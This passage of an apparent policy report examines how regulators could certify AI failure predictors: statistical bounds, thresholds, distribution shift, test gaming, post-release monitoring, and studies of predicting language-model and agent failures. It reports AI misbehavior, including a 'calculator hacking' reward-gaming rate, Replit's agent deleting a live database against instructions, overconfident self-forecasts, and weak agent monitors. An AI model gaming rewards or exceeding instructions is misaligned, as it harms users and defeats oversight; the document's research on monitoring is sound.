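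The rule should also name the formula for the upper bound, because that choice alone could determine whether a provider passes. Hoeffding's inequality, which is simpler than the exact calculation and allows for the worst possible spread of results, gives an upper bound of about 2.5% from the same counts.

A very low ceiling on the failure rate requires a large test. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper bound on p of about 3/n, which drug regulators know as the rule of three. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes its use for side effects that no patient had during a drug's trials. To show a failure rate below 0.1%, a provider needs about 3,000 unflagged cases with no failures. At 85% coverage, that means grading about 3,500 cases. A single failure raises the requirement to about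 4,750 unflagged cases.

Such a test can also reject predictors that meet the standard. One with a true residual rate of 0.05%, half the ceiling, has only about a 22% chance of completing 3,000 cases without a failure. Providers who want a fair chance of passing will have to pay for much larger tests, which favors large companies.

The rule of three applies to subgroups too. If a test includes 300 unflagged cases involving children and none fails, the examiner can conclude only that the failure rate for children is below about 1%. If three fail, the observed rate is 1%, but the upper bound is about 2.6%. If the system fails in a group at the overall rate of 1.2%, the examiner would need roughly 3,700 unflagged cases from that group to show that the rate is below the 1.5% ceiling. Testing many groups also makes it more likely that at least one will pass by chance. To be 95% confident about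 20 groups at once, the examiner has to test each more strictly, and 300 cases without a failure then show only that a group's rate is below about 2%. A regulator will probably have to accept looser ceilings for small groups, or require providers to collect extra cases from the groups where failures do the most harm.

Judging calibration within a band also takes many cases. In a band of 200 cases with a 10% forecast, anything from 12 to 28 failures would be unsurprising even if the forecast were exactly right.

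### Setting the threshold

The provider also has to choose the confidence level below which the system flags a case. Selective classification, in which a system answers when it is confident and abstains otherwise, offers a standard procedure. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, rank a batch of graded cases by confidence. They try a threshold in the middle, count the failures among the accepted cases and calculate the exact upper bound on the failure rate. If the bound is below the ceiling, they lower the threshold to accept more cases, and otherwise they raise it. Each step halves the remaining range, so 5,000 cases take about 13 tries. Every try is another chance to pass by luck, so they divide the permitted chance of error by the number of tries.

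The procedure was tested on an image classifier that correctly labeled about 93.5% of small photographs in ten categories. With a 1% ceiling on the error rate and 99.9% confidence, the procedure accepted 78.6% of new pictures, and the classifier was wrong on 0.92% of those.

Conformal methods give similar guarantees by comparing each new case with a batch of earlier ones. In the blood pressure example, the doctor builds a prediction formula from one set of patients, measures its errors on 99 others, and finds the 95th smallest error, say 6 mmHg. A new patient's error is equally likely to fall in any of the 100 positions in that ranking, so it has at least a 95% chance of being 6 mmHg or less. The doctor can then give each patient the formula's prediction plus or minus 6 mmHg.

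Conformal risk control adapts the idea to other kinds of loss, such as wrong answers. Kotte used it to set refusal thresholds for language models. The procedure fixes a list of 200 thresholds in advance and starts with the strictest, which lets the model answer only the cases with the highest confidence scores. It calculates the average loss on those answers, adds a margin for sampling error and, if the total is below a set ceiling, moves to the next threshold. It stops at the first threshold that fails and keeps the last one that passed. Because the order is fixed, the procedure does not have to divide the permitted chance of error among the thresholds. Kotte tried 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and ceiling, and certified between 51 and 80 of them at strict ceilings, depending on the formula for the margin.

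Both procedures use graded cases to choose the threshold, so the final test needs different cases. A provider that has seen the test results can move the threshold to exclude the failures it saw, which makes the predictor look better on those cases than it will on new ones. Yu and Liu therefore divide the data into three batches. The developer trains the system and its predictor on the first and uses the second to fix the candidate thresholds, the ceiling and the floor. The third batch is for certification and is used only once. A regulator could follow the same order by requiring the provider to hand over the frozen system, predictor and threshold before anyone opens the test cases.

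### When users' cases differ from the test cases

All these guarantees assume that users' cases come from the same population as the test cases. Suppose that 8,000 of the 8,500 unflagged cases in the example concern adults and 500 concern children, with 60 failures among the adults (0.75%) and 40 among the children (8%). If a children's hospital adopts the product and half of all unflagged cases now concern children, the residual failure rate rises from 1.2% to about 4.4%, even though the system and the predictor haven't changed.

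In practice, shifts in the data do void the guarantee that error will stay below a set ceiling. When Kotte set thresholds on one dataset and applied them to another, the error exceeded the ceiling in 14 of 16 transfers. Adjusting the threshold as results came in didn't bring the error below the ceiling in any of the 14. A separate monitor that saw the correct answer to every case did better because it certified none of the 16.

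An examiner who knows how the mix of cases has changed can adjust for it, for example by giving children's results more weight if the new users include more children. *Certify or Refuse* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many cases this requires when a regulator sets both a ceiling and a floor. Checking the ceiling requires graded cases, but ungraded cases from the new users are enough to check the floor, because an examiner can see whether the predictor flags a case even when the right answer is unknown. Close to the limit of what a system can achieve, halving the margin for error roughly quadruples the number of graded cases needed.

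They also proved that if the examiner knows only that the shift stays within some maximum size, no valid method can certify every system that deserves it, whatever the sample size. Their method works only if the shift changes the proportions of groups that the examiner defined in advance. In 1,024 simulated settings, a version given the exact shift issued 583 certificates, and a version that had to estimate it issued 8. None was wrong. On a real shift, from questions about Wikipedia articles to questions about news stories, the method issued no certificates. If regulators account for shift, "not shown to be safe for this use" will be a common result, and a provider will often have to test again with cases from the new setting.

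### Asking developers to predict test results

A regulator can also test whether a developer understands its own model. Alan Chan suggests "prediction evaluations" for this in *Evaluating Predictions of Model Behaviour*, a post for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization. The developer submits a model together with the results of its own tests. The regulator builds new tests of the same kind, usually with more varied inputs, and puts the developer in a monitored setting where it can't run them on the model. The regulator describes the tests in detail, and the developer predicts, yes or no, whether the model will succeed at each. The regulator compares these predictions with what the model does.

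If the developer does little better than chance, Chan suggests that the regulator could ask for more extensive tests, attach conditions such as stricter monitoring, or block deployment or further training until the developer predicts better. This resembles the full requirement for failure predictors, since the developer has to show before release that its forecasts are accurate on unseen cases. But Chan's test measures what the developer's staff understand, and the proposal includes no way to warn users about particular cases after release.

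Chan acknowledges that running more tests may be simpler and more informative than predicting their results, and that a model that keeps passing may be safe even if some details surprise its makers. Perhaps nobody can predict such results well, in which case the scores wouldn't separate careful developers from careless ones. Penalizing developers more heavily for underestimating dangerous abilities would tempt them to overestimate. Chan suggests grading the reasoning behind each prediction, or looking for developers who consistently overestimate.

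The yes-or-no format also makes 50% the wrong baseline for chance unless the model succeeds on about half of the tests. A developer whose model succeeds on 95% of them can answer yes every time and be right 95% of the time. Chan suggests comparing the developer with outsiders who know only basic facts about the model, which would partly fix this because the outsiders could also answer yes every time. Asking for probabilities would help more.

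OpenAI has tried something close to this on its own models. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took conversations from an earlier model's real use, had the new model write the next reply and counted how often it misbehaved. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions in 20 categories before looking at the matching figures from actual use, although the method included a change made after the model's release. Across several GPT-5 models, they also compared the simulation with OpenAI's existing tests on difficult prompts, in the categories where they could compare the two. When a misbehavior rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 92% of these categories and the existing tests did so in 54%.

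Overall, the predicted rates were no more accurate than assuming that GPT-5.4 would misbehave as often as its predecessor. For one behavior, "calculator hacking", the predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the largest errors seemed to come from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools behaved, and engineers may be able to fix those differences. Forecasts of overall rates can't replace a failure predictor, which has to forecast case by case, but these show that a developer can commit to numbers before release and publish how wrong they were.

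### Ways to game the test

A provider that controls the test cases can pass by adding easy ones. Suppose it adds to the example 10,000 trivial questions that the system answers correctly and the predictor doesn't flag. The residual failure rate falls from 1.2% to 0.5%, coverage rises from 85% to 92.5% and AUROC rises from 0.84 to 0.87, though neither the system nor the predictor has improved. Pooling easy and hard tasks can inflate AUROC in the same way in honest research, including studies of software agents. The best defense is to draw cases at random from real use, as Williams and colleagues did, and to report hard groups separately. Before a first release there is no real use, so the examiner needs cases from a similar product or a limited trial.

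A more familiar danger is that a provider obtains the test cases and trains its assessor on the answers. The assessor will then do well on those cases without having learned to predict failures. Chan suggests giving the developer only a general description of the tests, or describing some and withholding others. Chan also suggests limiting the developer's time, computing power and access to the model, but says the limits must still allow accurate predictions about a model that people understand well.

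Repeated attempts also leak information, even if the cases stay secret, because the provider can learn something from each pass or fail. If the cases are fresh every time, a provider that keeps trying can still pass by luck. A predictor whose true failure rate is exactly at the ceiling should pass about 5% of the time, but over 20 separate attempts it has a 64% chance of passing at least once. The rule should therefore take earlier attempts into account and require more confidence after each failed attempt.

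The definition of failure may be the easiest part of the test to manipulate. The provider of a medical chatbot could define failure as stating a wrong dose, so that leaving out a dangerous interaction between two drugs counts as a success. If 40 of the 100 unflagged failures in the example were omissions of this kind, the reported rate would fall from 1.2% to 0.7%. A provider could also count "please ask your doctor" as a success. The chatbot could then avoid every hard question without being flagged, which would defeat the purpose of the coverage floor. Someone other than the provider should write the standard, and it should count an unhelpful reply as a failure or a refusal.

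Even an honest list of failures can be incomplete. After release, Williams and colleagues look for important kinds of misbehavior that were missing from the list they finalized beforehand. A regulator could require the same search.

### Monitoring after release

A pass applies to one version of a system on one set of cases, so the predictor has to be checked regularly after release. This is difficult mainly because users' cases come without correct answers. Some methods can monitor a model without them, but according to *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026), these methods rely on the assumption that the model's own confidence is well calibrated, which is hard to verify. For a failure predictor, that would mean assuming what the monitor is supposed to check.

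Their alternative needs correct answers for only a few cases. Another model grades most cases, and people grade a small sample to correct its errors. Suppose the grading model finds failures in 1.0% of 50,000 unflagged cases. In a separate sample of 2,000, it again finds 1.0%, but people find 1.6%, so the corrected estimate is 1.6%. The monitor raises an alarm when the lower bound on the average failure rate since release exceeds the upper bound on the rate before release by more than a set tolerance. The provider can check every day without increasing the overall chance of a false alarm, whereas daily checks with ordinary statistical tests often increase it.

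But averaging over the whole period since release makes the alarm slow. If a system fails on 1% of cases for 100 weeks and then on 5%, the average takes another 33 weeks to reach 2%. A rule should probably restart the average at fixed intervals, perhaps every quarter.

Flagged cases are harder to monitor. If the system refuses a case, nobody learns whether it would have failed, and if a person takes over, the outcome reflects only the person's performance. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, notes that the data for judging a new system often come from the decisions it is supposed to improve. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) discusses a version familiar in medicine, where doctors confirm a disease only in patients they chose to test, so accuracy figures from those patients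 can mislead. Tests before release therefore have the same problem if they use old hospital records.

If flagged cases are never run, the provider can't tell which refusals were needless. If an update fixes the weakness that used to cause most of the flags, the residual failure rate will look fine even though 15% of users are still being refused needlessly. The provider can check for this by running a random sample of flagged cases in the background and grading the outputs without giving them to users. In the example, a tenth of the flagged cases is 150, and about 40 of those should fail. If only 10 do, the predictor is flagging far too many cases. An agent would have to attempt such cases in an isolated copy of its environment so that it can't delete anyone's files.

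Data on unflagged cases is also incomplete. A provider that relies on complaints will count only failures that users noticed, so it will miss a wrong dose that a pharmacist trusted. Grading a random sample of unflagged cases is more expensive but avoids this bias.

A new version of the system, the predictor or the threshold should trigger a new test straight away. For a chatbot, this should include changes to its standing instructions or tools. A new group of users or a new purpose should also trigger a test, as the children's hospital shows. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehavior often varied more during one model's time in use than between one model and the next, though changes to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Testing only new versions would therefore miss much of this variation.

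Other triggers come from the monitoring: an alarm about the residual failure rate, coverage below the floor, a sudden change in the share of flagged cases, or a serious failure in a case with a very low forecast. The last needs some judgment, because about 1,000 of every million cases with a correct forecast of 0.1% will fail. One such failure doesn't show that the predictor is broken, but several of the same kind suggest that the original test left out a group of cases. If the regulator accepts a smaller test before release in return for more evidence afterwards, as the US Food and Drug Administration sometimes does with medical devices, it should specify these triggers in the approval.

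## How well the failures of language models and agents can be predicted

Studies from 2025 and 2026 found that language models' failures are harder to predict than those of the imaginary car A, which fails on winding roads, but easier than those of car F, which fails without any pattern. The failures are much easier to predict when a new case closely resembles the cases used to train the predictor. Most of these studies tested models that are now one to two years old.

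### Rating tasks by what they demand

Assessors perform best when every question is described by the abilities it requires, on the same scales for every kind of task. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* sets out 18 such scales. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five cover branches of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it involves. Ten easy additions marked as one exercise need no more mathematical ability than a single addition, but they give more chances to make a mistake.

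Each scale runs from 0 (no demand) to 5 or more. In one well-known puzzle, Anne moves Sally's marble while Sally is away, and the question is where Sally will look for it. The puzzle might rate 4 for understanding other minds and 0 for quantitative reasoning. A nineteenth number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a system can get a multiple-choice question right by luck.

A language model rates each question's demands, following written rubrics with three example questions for each level. The researchers used it to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, then tested 15 language models on them. For each scale, they plotted how a model's success rate fell as the demand rose. The model's ability on that scale is roughly the level at which it succeeds half the time. To keep other difficulties from distorting the curve, they counted a question at level 3, for example,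 only if none of its other demands was higher than 3.

Suppose a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, and a question demands 0, 4, 1 and 0. The model will probably fail, because the question demands 4 on the second scale and the model's ability there is only 2. Unlike a forecast from text embeddings, this forecast comes with a reason that a hospital or a regulator can examine.

To make the forecasts, the researchers trained a separate random forest for each model on the 19 numbers. They compared it with a random forest that used word embeddings and with a copy of Llama-3.1-8B trained on the text of the questions. They tested the assessors first on new questions from familiar tasks, then on tasks missing from the training data, and finally on whole benchmarks missing from it. The averages below give more weight to the more accurate models.

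| | Demand ratings | Word embeddings | Trained Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks: AUROC | 0.839 | 0.805 | 0.840 |
| Familiar tasks: calibration error | 1.1 points | 3.2 points | 4.3 points |
| New tasks: AUROC | 0.810 | 0.740 | 0.788 |
| New tasks: calibration error | 2.2 points | 4.7 points | 7.5 points |
| New benchmarks: AUROC | 0.747 | 0.480 | 0.692 |
| New benchmarks: calibration error | 3.7 points | 11.4 points | 12.1 points |

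On familiar tasks, the predictor trained on demand ratings ranked failures no better than the trained Llama did, but it was better calibrated. Once the questions were rated, training it took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, compared with 300 hours on a graphics processor for the Llama. Using only six of the rating scales gave similar results.

On new benchmarks, the embedding assessor did worse than chance. Its AUROC for OpenAI's GPT-4o was 0.398, which means it tended to rate the model's failures as safer than its successes. On familiar tasks it had scored 0.852 for the same model, so a provider that tested only on those tasks would have missed the problem.

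Predictions from the demand ratings worsened much less, but the drop was larger for reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. For GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, AUROC fell from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks. For o1, an early OpenAI reasoning model, it fell from 0.853 to 0.710. The researchers blame gaps in the training data, including a shortage of questions hard enough for o1, which got 84% of the whole set right and often succeeded even at level 5. Both models date from 2024. The leading models of late 2026 reason at length, so o1's 0.710 is probably the better guide to them. They would also fail on few of these questions, so studying their failures would require a much harder set.

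The calibration figures look better than they are. With a gap of 3.7 percentage points, cases given a 5% chance of failure would actually fail about 1% or 9% of the time, which is far outside the margin of one fifth in the combined test above.

### Coverage under strict error limits

PredictaBoard, the benchmark that pairs language models with simple predictors, shows less success at predicting failures. Pacchiardi and colleagues used results from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with more than 11,000 questions. They trained 12 predictors for each of 41 models, combining four ways of turning a question into numbers with three kinds of classifier. Each predictor saw only the question. Most of the 492 pairs distinguished failures from correct answers about as well as chance, and only a few came near an AUROC of 0.7.

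The most accurate model, an August 2024 version of GPT-4o, got about 75% of the questions right. With an error limit of 20%, the best pairs of model and predictor could accept a good share of questions, because the predictor had to remove only some of the failures. The share dropped sharply at a limit of 10% and fell to nearly zero at limits below 5%.

Almost all the missing coverage was due to the predictors rather than the models' own error rates. By Kotte's formula, a perfect predictor for a model that is wrong 25% of the time could meet a 1% limit on errors among accepted answers and still accept about 76% of the questions.

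Pacchiardi and colleagues looked at the worst mistakes of the pair that did best at the 20% limit. The five failures the predictor had rated safest were mostly short questions that looked straightforward. The five successes it had rated riskiest were long, and many concerned law or engineering. They conclude that the forecasts were reasonable and that the model failed on unexpected questions. Alternatively, the predictor may simply have learned to treat long questions as hard.

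The mix of questions probably explains much of the difference between the AUROC of 0.84 in the general-scales study and 0.7 at best on MMLU-Pro. The general-scales set ranges from trivial to very hard across 63 tasks, so an assessor can get a high AUROC by separating easy tasks from hard ones. That is harder to do on MMLU-Pro, which is a single exam. A product with one narrow job, such as answering questions about drug doses, may well be closer to MMLU-Pro, so its provider shouldn't expect 0.84.

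The predictors did worse again on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems absent from their training data, and different pairs performed best. But the predictors were deliberately basic and had no access to the models' activations, which have given better forecasts in other studies. The results are a starting point for better predictors. The models date from 2024 or earlier.

### Whether a model's tendencies add anything

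Lack of ability isn't the only reason a model fails. A model that can identify questions beyond its knowledge may still answer them instead of declining, because it tends to answer everything. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested whether measuring such tendencies, which they call propensities, improves forecasts.

More ability never hurts, but a tendency can be too strong or too weak. One of their examples offers a choice between a certain $10, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The second option is worth the most on average, at $15. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one gambles on the $500, so both fail. They therefore model the chance of success as a hill:

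P(success) = A · σ(a(θ − l)) · σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the strength of the model's tendency, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question, and a sets how steeply the curve rises and falls. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, and A scales the peak to 1. If u is infinite, the second factor disappears and the formula becomes the usual one for ability, where more is always better.

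The first test used 360 questions about short texts, half of them unanswerable from the texts. Instructions made the models either less likely to answer or more likely to overreach. An assessor that used the 18 demand ratings had an average AUROC of 0.67 to 0.69. Adding a rating for how strongly each question prompts a model to answer beyond its knowledge raised this by a little under 0.02.

That test suited the method because overreaching was the main danger in it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then tested 12 models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Meta on six existing benchmarks that were not designed around a tendency. On familiar benchmarks, the ratings for tendencies added 0.0015, which could easily be chance. On a benchmark that the assessor had not seen, they added 0.019, with gains for 10 of the 12 models. This is a real improvement where forecasts are weakest, but it is small compared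 with the drop of about 0.09 for the demand ratings between familiar tasks and new benchmarks. The researchers expect tendencies to matter more in long agent tasks, which they have not tested.

### What models forecast about themselves

An assessor needs thousands of graded results, so a provider might prefer to ask the model itself for a forecast. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked Llama, GPT and Claude models for their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. Every model's average forecast was higher than its success rate. Most models still did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models were generally no better at this, except in the Claude family, where overconfidence fell steadily as capability rose.

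The study tested models with step-by-step reasoning switched off, because a reasoning model could have solved a short task while forecasting. The result therefore applies to quick forecasts made before any work on the task. The newest models in the study, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, came out in autumn 2025, about a year before the leading models of late 2026.

A second experiment tested whether models learn from failure. Each model received nine job offers in a row and saw the result of each job it accepted. A success earned $1 and a failure lost $1. The model could solve half of the jobs, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average, while perfect forecasts would earn 50 cents per offer. All the models stayed overconfident, even after repeated failures. GPT-4.1 kept accepting too many offers and earned roughly nothing. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half by the fifth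 offer, and its profits rose.

Claude Sonnet 3.5 had become more reluctant to accept tasks, but no better at telling which ones it could do. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions made sense given their stated chances of success, so the poor decisions came from inflated forecasts. An outside examiner can use graded cases to correct inflated forecasts, but this doesn't change the ranking of the tasks, which determines how much coverage remains under a strict limit.

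Part of the weakness may come from asking models for their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks and then rate themselves from 1 to 10 on confidence and six other qualities, including how much effort the question had taken and how able they were to answer it. The models included GPT-5.2 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. The researchers were interested only in whether the effort rating predicts errors, not in what "effort" means for a language model.

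Models' ratings of other aspects of a task, such as the effort it required, often predicted errors better than their confidence did. On the harder tasks, the best single rating for each model beat confidence by an average of 6.7 AUROC points for the proprietary models and 8.9 for the open ones. Because the researchers picked the best rating after seeing the results, a provider that had to choose in advance would gain somewhat less. Effort usually predicted errors best on questions that need reasoning, while confidence and ability were more often best on questions that need recall. Effort ratings were also less optimistic. Ratings of how pleasant a task was, or how it affected the model's self-esteem, added almost nothing.

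A small classifier trained on all seven ratings did better still. On the harder tasks, its AUROC was about 11 points higher than that of confidence alone for proprietary models and 17 points higher for open ones, whereas averaging the ratings made the forecasts worse. This supports giving an assessor several kinds of self-report, not just confidence.

The same study shows that such forecasts are far from enough to make a product safe. On the harder tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 28% right when it had to answer every question. When it could decline after considering its confidence, it was right on 35% of the questions it answered. When it also considered effort and ability, this rose to 41%, so most of its answers were still wrong. Gemini 3 Flash hardly declined anything, and its accuracy rose only from 52.4% to 53.2%, even though its advance ratings were informative. A provider would therefore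 do better to apply the threshold outside the model than to let the model decide.

Regardless of the rating, failures were easier to predict on recall than on multi-step reasoning, and on questions with one correct answer than on matters of judgment. A single AUROC requirement for all uses of a general-purpose model would therefore be lenient for a trivia service and harsh for a legal adviser.

### Agents: hard tasks and failing attempts

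An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded, and some of those actions cannot be undone. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models as agents on two benchmarks and measured consistency, robustness and predictability alongside accuracy. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much faster than reliability. Rabanser and colleagues conclude that consistency and predictability need the most urgent work.

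An agent's failures are harder to predict when its results vary between attempts at the same task. Rabanser and colleagues score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the agent's success rate over repeated attempts. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, one that succeeds nine times in ten scores 0.64, and one that succeeds half the time scores 0. In the last case, the best forecast before the agent starts is a 50% chance of success, and a better one requires watching the attempt.

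Letting models update their forecasts as they worked helped less than researchers expected. In their third experiment, Barkan and colleagues gave ten models 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs, and asked for a new forecast after every tool call. All the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked. Their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which at first made it easier to tell those tasks from the ones they would fail, but their confidence on the failures slowly caught up. Only four of the ten models were clearly better at distinguishing their successes from their failures after finishing than after the first step. Reasoning models did no better than the others.

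Other researchers report much better results, with AUROC between 0.85 and 0.94 for programs that monitor agents. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) explain why these scores can mislead. They describe an agent that tries ten times to fix each of two bugs from Django, a web framework. It fixes the first nine times and the second once. A predictor that never watches the agent gives every attempt at the first bug a 10% chance of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% chance.

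AUROC compares every failure with every success, and ten of each make 100 pairs. In 81 pairs, the failure is on the hard bug and the success is on the easy one, so the predictor ranks them correctly. In another 18, both attempts are on the same bug, so they tie and count for half a point each. The predictor ranks the last pair incorrectly. The total is 90 out of 100, an AUROC of 0.9. But the AUROC on each bug alone is 0.5, because the predictor does not distinguish which attempts at the same bug will fail.

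With two bugs, 18% of the pairs compare attempts at the same task. In a large benchmark, almost none do. If w is the share of pairs from the same task and model, then

pooled AUROC = w × (AUROC within tasks) + (1 − w) × (AUROC across tasks)

In the collections that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues studied, w was at most 0.00068. If a monitor improved from chance to perfection at spotting failing attempts, the pooled score would rise by about 0.0003, which is too small to notice in a published result.

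One study's largest collection holds about 80,000 attempts at software tasks by three Llama 3 models. The researchers trained predictors on the first few turns of each attempt and compared them with one that used only the model's past failure rate on that task.

| What the predictor uses | AUROC, all attempts pooled | AUROC, same task and model |
|---|---|---|
| First 2 turns | 0.644 | 0.517 |
| First 5 turns | 0.686 | 0.543 |
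| First 10 turns | 0.722 | 0.599 |
| First 20 turns | 0.746 | 0.653 |
| Past failure rate only | 0.945 | 0.500 |

The signal grows as an attempt goes on, at least for these models. It was much weaker for Qwen3-Coder-480B, a stronger open model from 2025, whose attempts at the same task were still indistinguishable after 20 turns. Across 17 models on another benchmark, AUROC within tasks was 0.832 for the weakest model but below 0.5 for the two strongest. These models differ in more than capability, so this is only a correlation. If it holds, monitoring will become harder as agents improve, perhaps because strong agents make fewer obvious mistakes.

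Better tools also did poorly at predicting which attempts at the same task would fail. EarlyEval, a published monitor, reached a pooled AUROC of 0.72 before the agent had done anything, so all of that score came from the task. Within tasks, its AUROC stayed below 0.58 even at the end of an attempt. Probes on two open models' activations averaged 0.51 within tasks in the first ten turns. For one of the models, the data ruled out a value above about 0.55, but not a smaller effect.

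They also found that some studies test these monitors a quarter of the way through an attempt, a point nobody can identify until the attempt has ended. Since an attempt's length is related to failure, the choice of test point reveals something about whether the attempt failed. One monitor, Automata, had an AUROC of 0.630 at the quarter mark and 0.566 after a fixed number of turns that gave it about as much to observe. A test required by law should use only fixed points, such as the fifth turn.

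### When stopping an agent is worthwhile

If a provider knows that a task is hard before an agent starts, it can refuse the task, send it to a stronger model or ask a person to do it. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues cite a predictor that used only features of the task and reached an AUROC of 0.841 on SWE-bench Verified tasks it had not seen. With the bug report alone, it reached 0.786.

Researchers replayed recorded attempts under a fixed computing budget to compare predicting success before an attempt with predicting failure during it. One agent solved 53 tasks when it took them in turn and 162 when it chose them using another model's success rates. With perfect knowledge of the success rates, it would have solved 173. In a similar test with another agent, adding a monitor that stopped attempts predicted to fail reduced the number of solved tasks by between 0.6 and 4.2, which could be chance.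 Stopping attempts without choosing tasks carefully was much worse.

In simulations with monitors of varying quality, a monitor needed a within-task AUROC of about 0.84 to 0.93 after five turns before stopping attempts gave a net benefit. The early monitors in the study reached 0.50 to 0.55.

This threshold is based on the cost of computing, however, whereas a safety regulator cares about harm. Rabanser and colleagues recall that Replit's coding assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. If a failed attempt could do that, preventing it matters more than letting a few good attempts finish, so a weaker monitor could be worth having. It would still have to do clearly better than chance, and most of the early monitors don't.

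Monitoring later in a run looks more promising. On software tasks, a system called FailFast–RestartSmart raises no alarms during the first 20 steps and tracks how many of the program's tests pass. According to Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues, it cut computation by 15% to 20% while stopping 5% of the attempts that would have succeeded. Waiting 20 steps is acceptable if the agent works on a copy of the code, but not if it can send payments at step three.

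Developers can also train an agent to forecast its own outcome. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, to state at each step its chance of finishing the task. The reward was 1 minus the squared error of the forecast, so honest forecasts earned the most on average. In a text-based game about household chores, calibration error fell from 42 percentage points to below 12, and the agent completed as many tasks as before.

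Most of the improvement again came from recognizing hard tasks, which the trained agent could do from its first step. Telling good attempts from bad ones at the same task remained difficult, though there was some early signal in one of the games. In two of three environments, the number of steps and the length of the output in recorded attempts predicted failure as well as the trained forecasts did. After Hathidara removed the influence of both, the forecasts still had some predictive value, with AUROC between 0.63 and 0.81.

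Asking other agents to check an agent's work may not help, because agents with the same weaknesses can agree on a wrong answer. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) lists this false consensus among the sources of uncertainty in systems with several agents. An agent's own report on its finished work may also be unreliable. Barkan and colleagues cite two earlier studies in which many models were more overconfident after answering short questions than before.

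### Familiar tasks, new tasks and long agent runs

AUROC values are hard to relate to a legal requirement, so a rough conversion to coverage may help. This example uses a system that fails on 5% of cases and the invented ceiling of 1.5% on the residual failure rate. If the predictor's scores for failures and for successes form two bell curves of equal width, the remaining coverage can be calculated from the AUROC.

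| Setting | AUROC | Coverage left |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, demand ratings | 0.84 | About 70% |
| New tasks, demand ratings | 0.81 | About 61% |
| New benchmarks, demand ratings | 0.75 | About 38% |
| Agent on a software task, before it starts | 0.84 | About 70% |
| Agent on the same task, after five turns | 0.54 | Practically none |

These estimates depend a good deal on the bell curves. The invented predictor in the 10,000-case example also had an AUROC of 0.84, but it kept 85% coverage because its errors were distributed more favorably. Real predictors could do better or worse than these estimates, and PredictaBoard's results at strict limits suggest that some would do much worse.

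For familiar tasks, a provider could plausibly meet a moderate ceiling if the regulator let the system decline perhaps a third of its cases. At this level of accuracy, the provider could not meet the hypothetical 80% coverage floor unless the system failed less often to begin with.

Failures are harder to predict the less familiar the task is. Predictors that use demand ratings do almost as well on an unfamiliar task from a known benchmark, but their coverage falls by nearly half on an entirely new benchmark. Predictors that use embeddings can fail completely on a new benchmark. People give general-purpose models new kinds of tasks every day, so passing a forecasting test on familiar tasks is weak evidence of how predictable a model's failures will be in much of its use.

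For long agent runs, the evidence supports forecasting failure before the agent starts, but there is little support for forecasting it in the early turns. Agents also fail far more than 5% of the time on current benchmarks. The Qwen3-Coder agent failed on 52% of its attempts. By Kotte's formula, even with a perfect predictor, the agent would have to refuse 51% of them to meet the 1.5% ceiling. Better forecasts alone could not make such an agent both safe and widely useful.

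## What is done when a failure is forecast

A failure forecast is useful only if it changes what happens to the case. If the predictor flags the pharmacist's question about a maximum dose, the provider can have the chatbot refuse to answer, pass the question to a person or another model, ask for better input, or show the answer with a warning.

Refusal is the simplest response for the organization to implement. The predictor only has to rank cases well enough for a tested threshold to work, before anyone uses the output. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a company that rejects a prompt if it predicts that its model would respond with unsafe content. But a refusal leaves the user with the original problem. The pharmacist can look in a reference book, but a patient at home may guess.

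Passing cases to a person requires someone with the training and time to handle them. A radiologist may have both, but the driver of a moving car may not. The person also has to do better than the system on the flagged cases, and a forecast that the system will fail doesn't show that they would. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) tested one method that addresses this by training a second model to predict human errors, then comparing the system's confidence with the person's likely performance before handing a case over.

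To choose another model, the provider needs a forecast for each candidate. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that many routers, programs that send each question to one of several models, pick the model most likely to succeed without making these forecasts. Such a router wouldn't satisfy a law requiring failure forecasts, because the best of several models may still be likely to fail.

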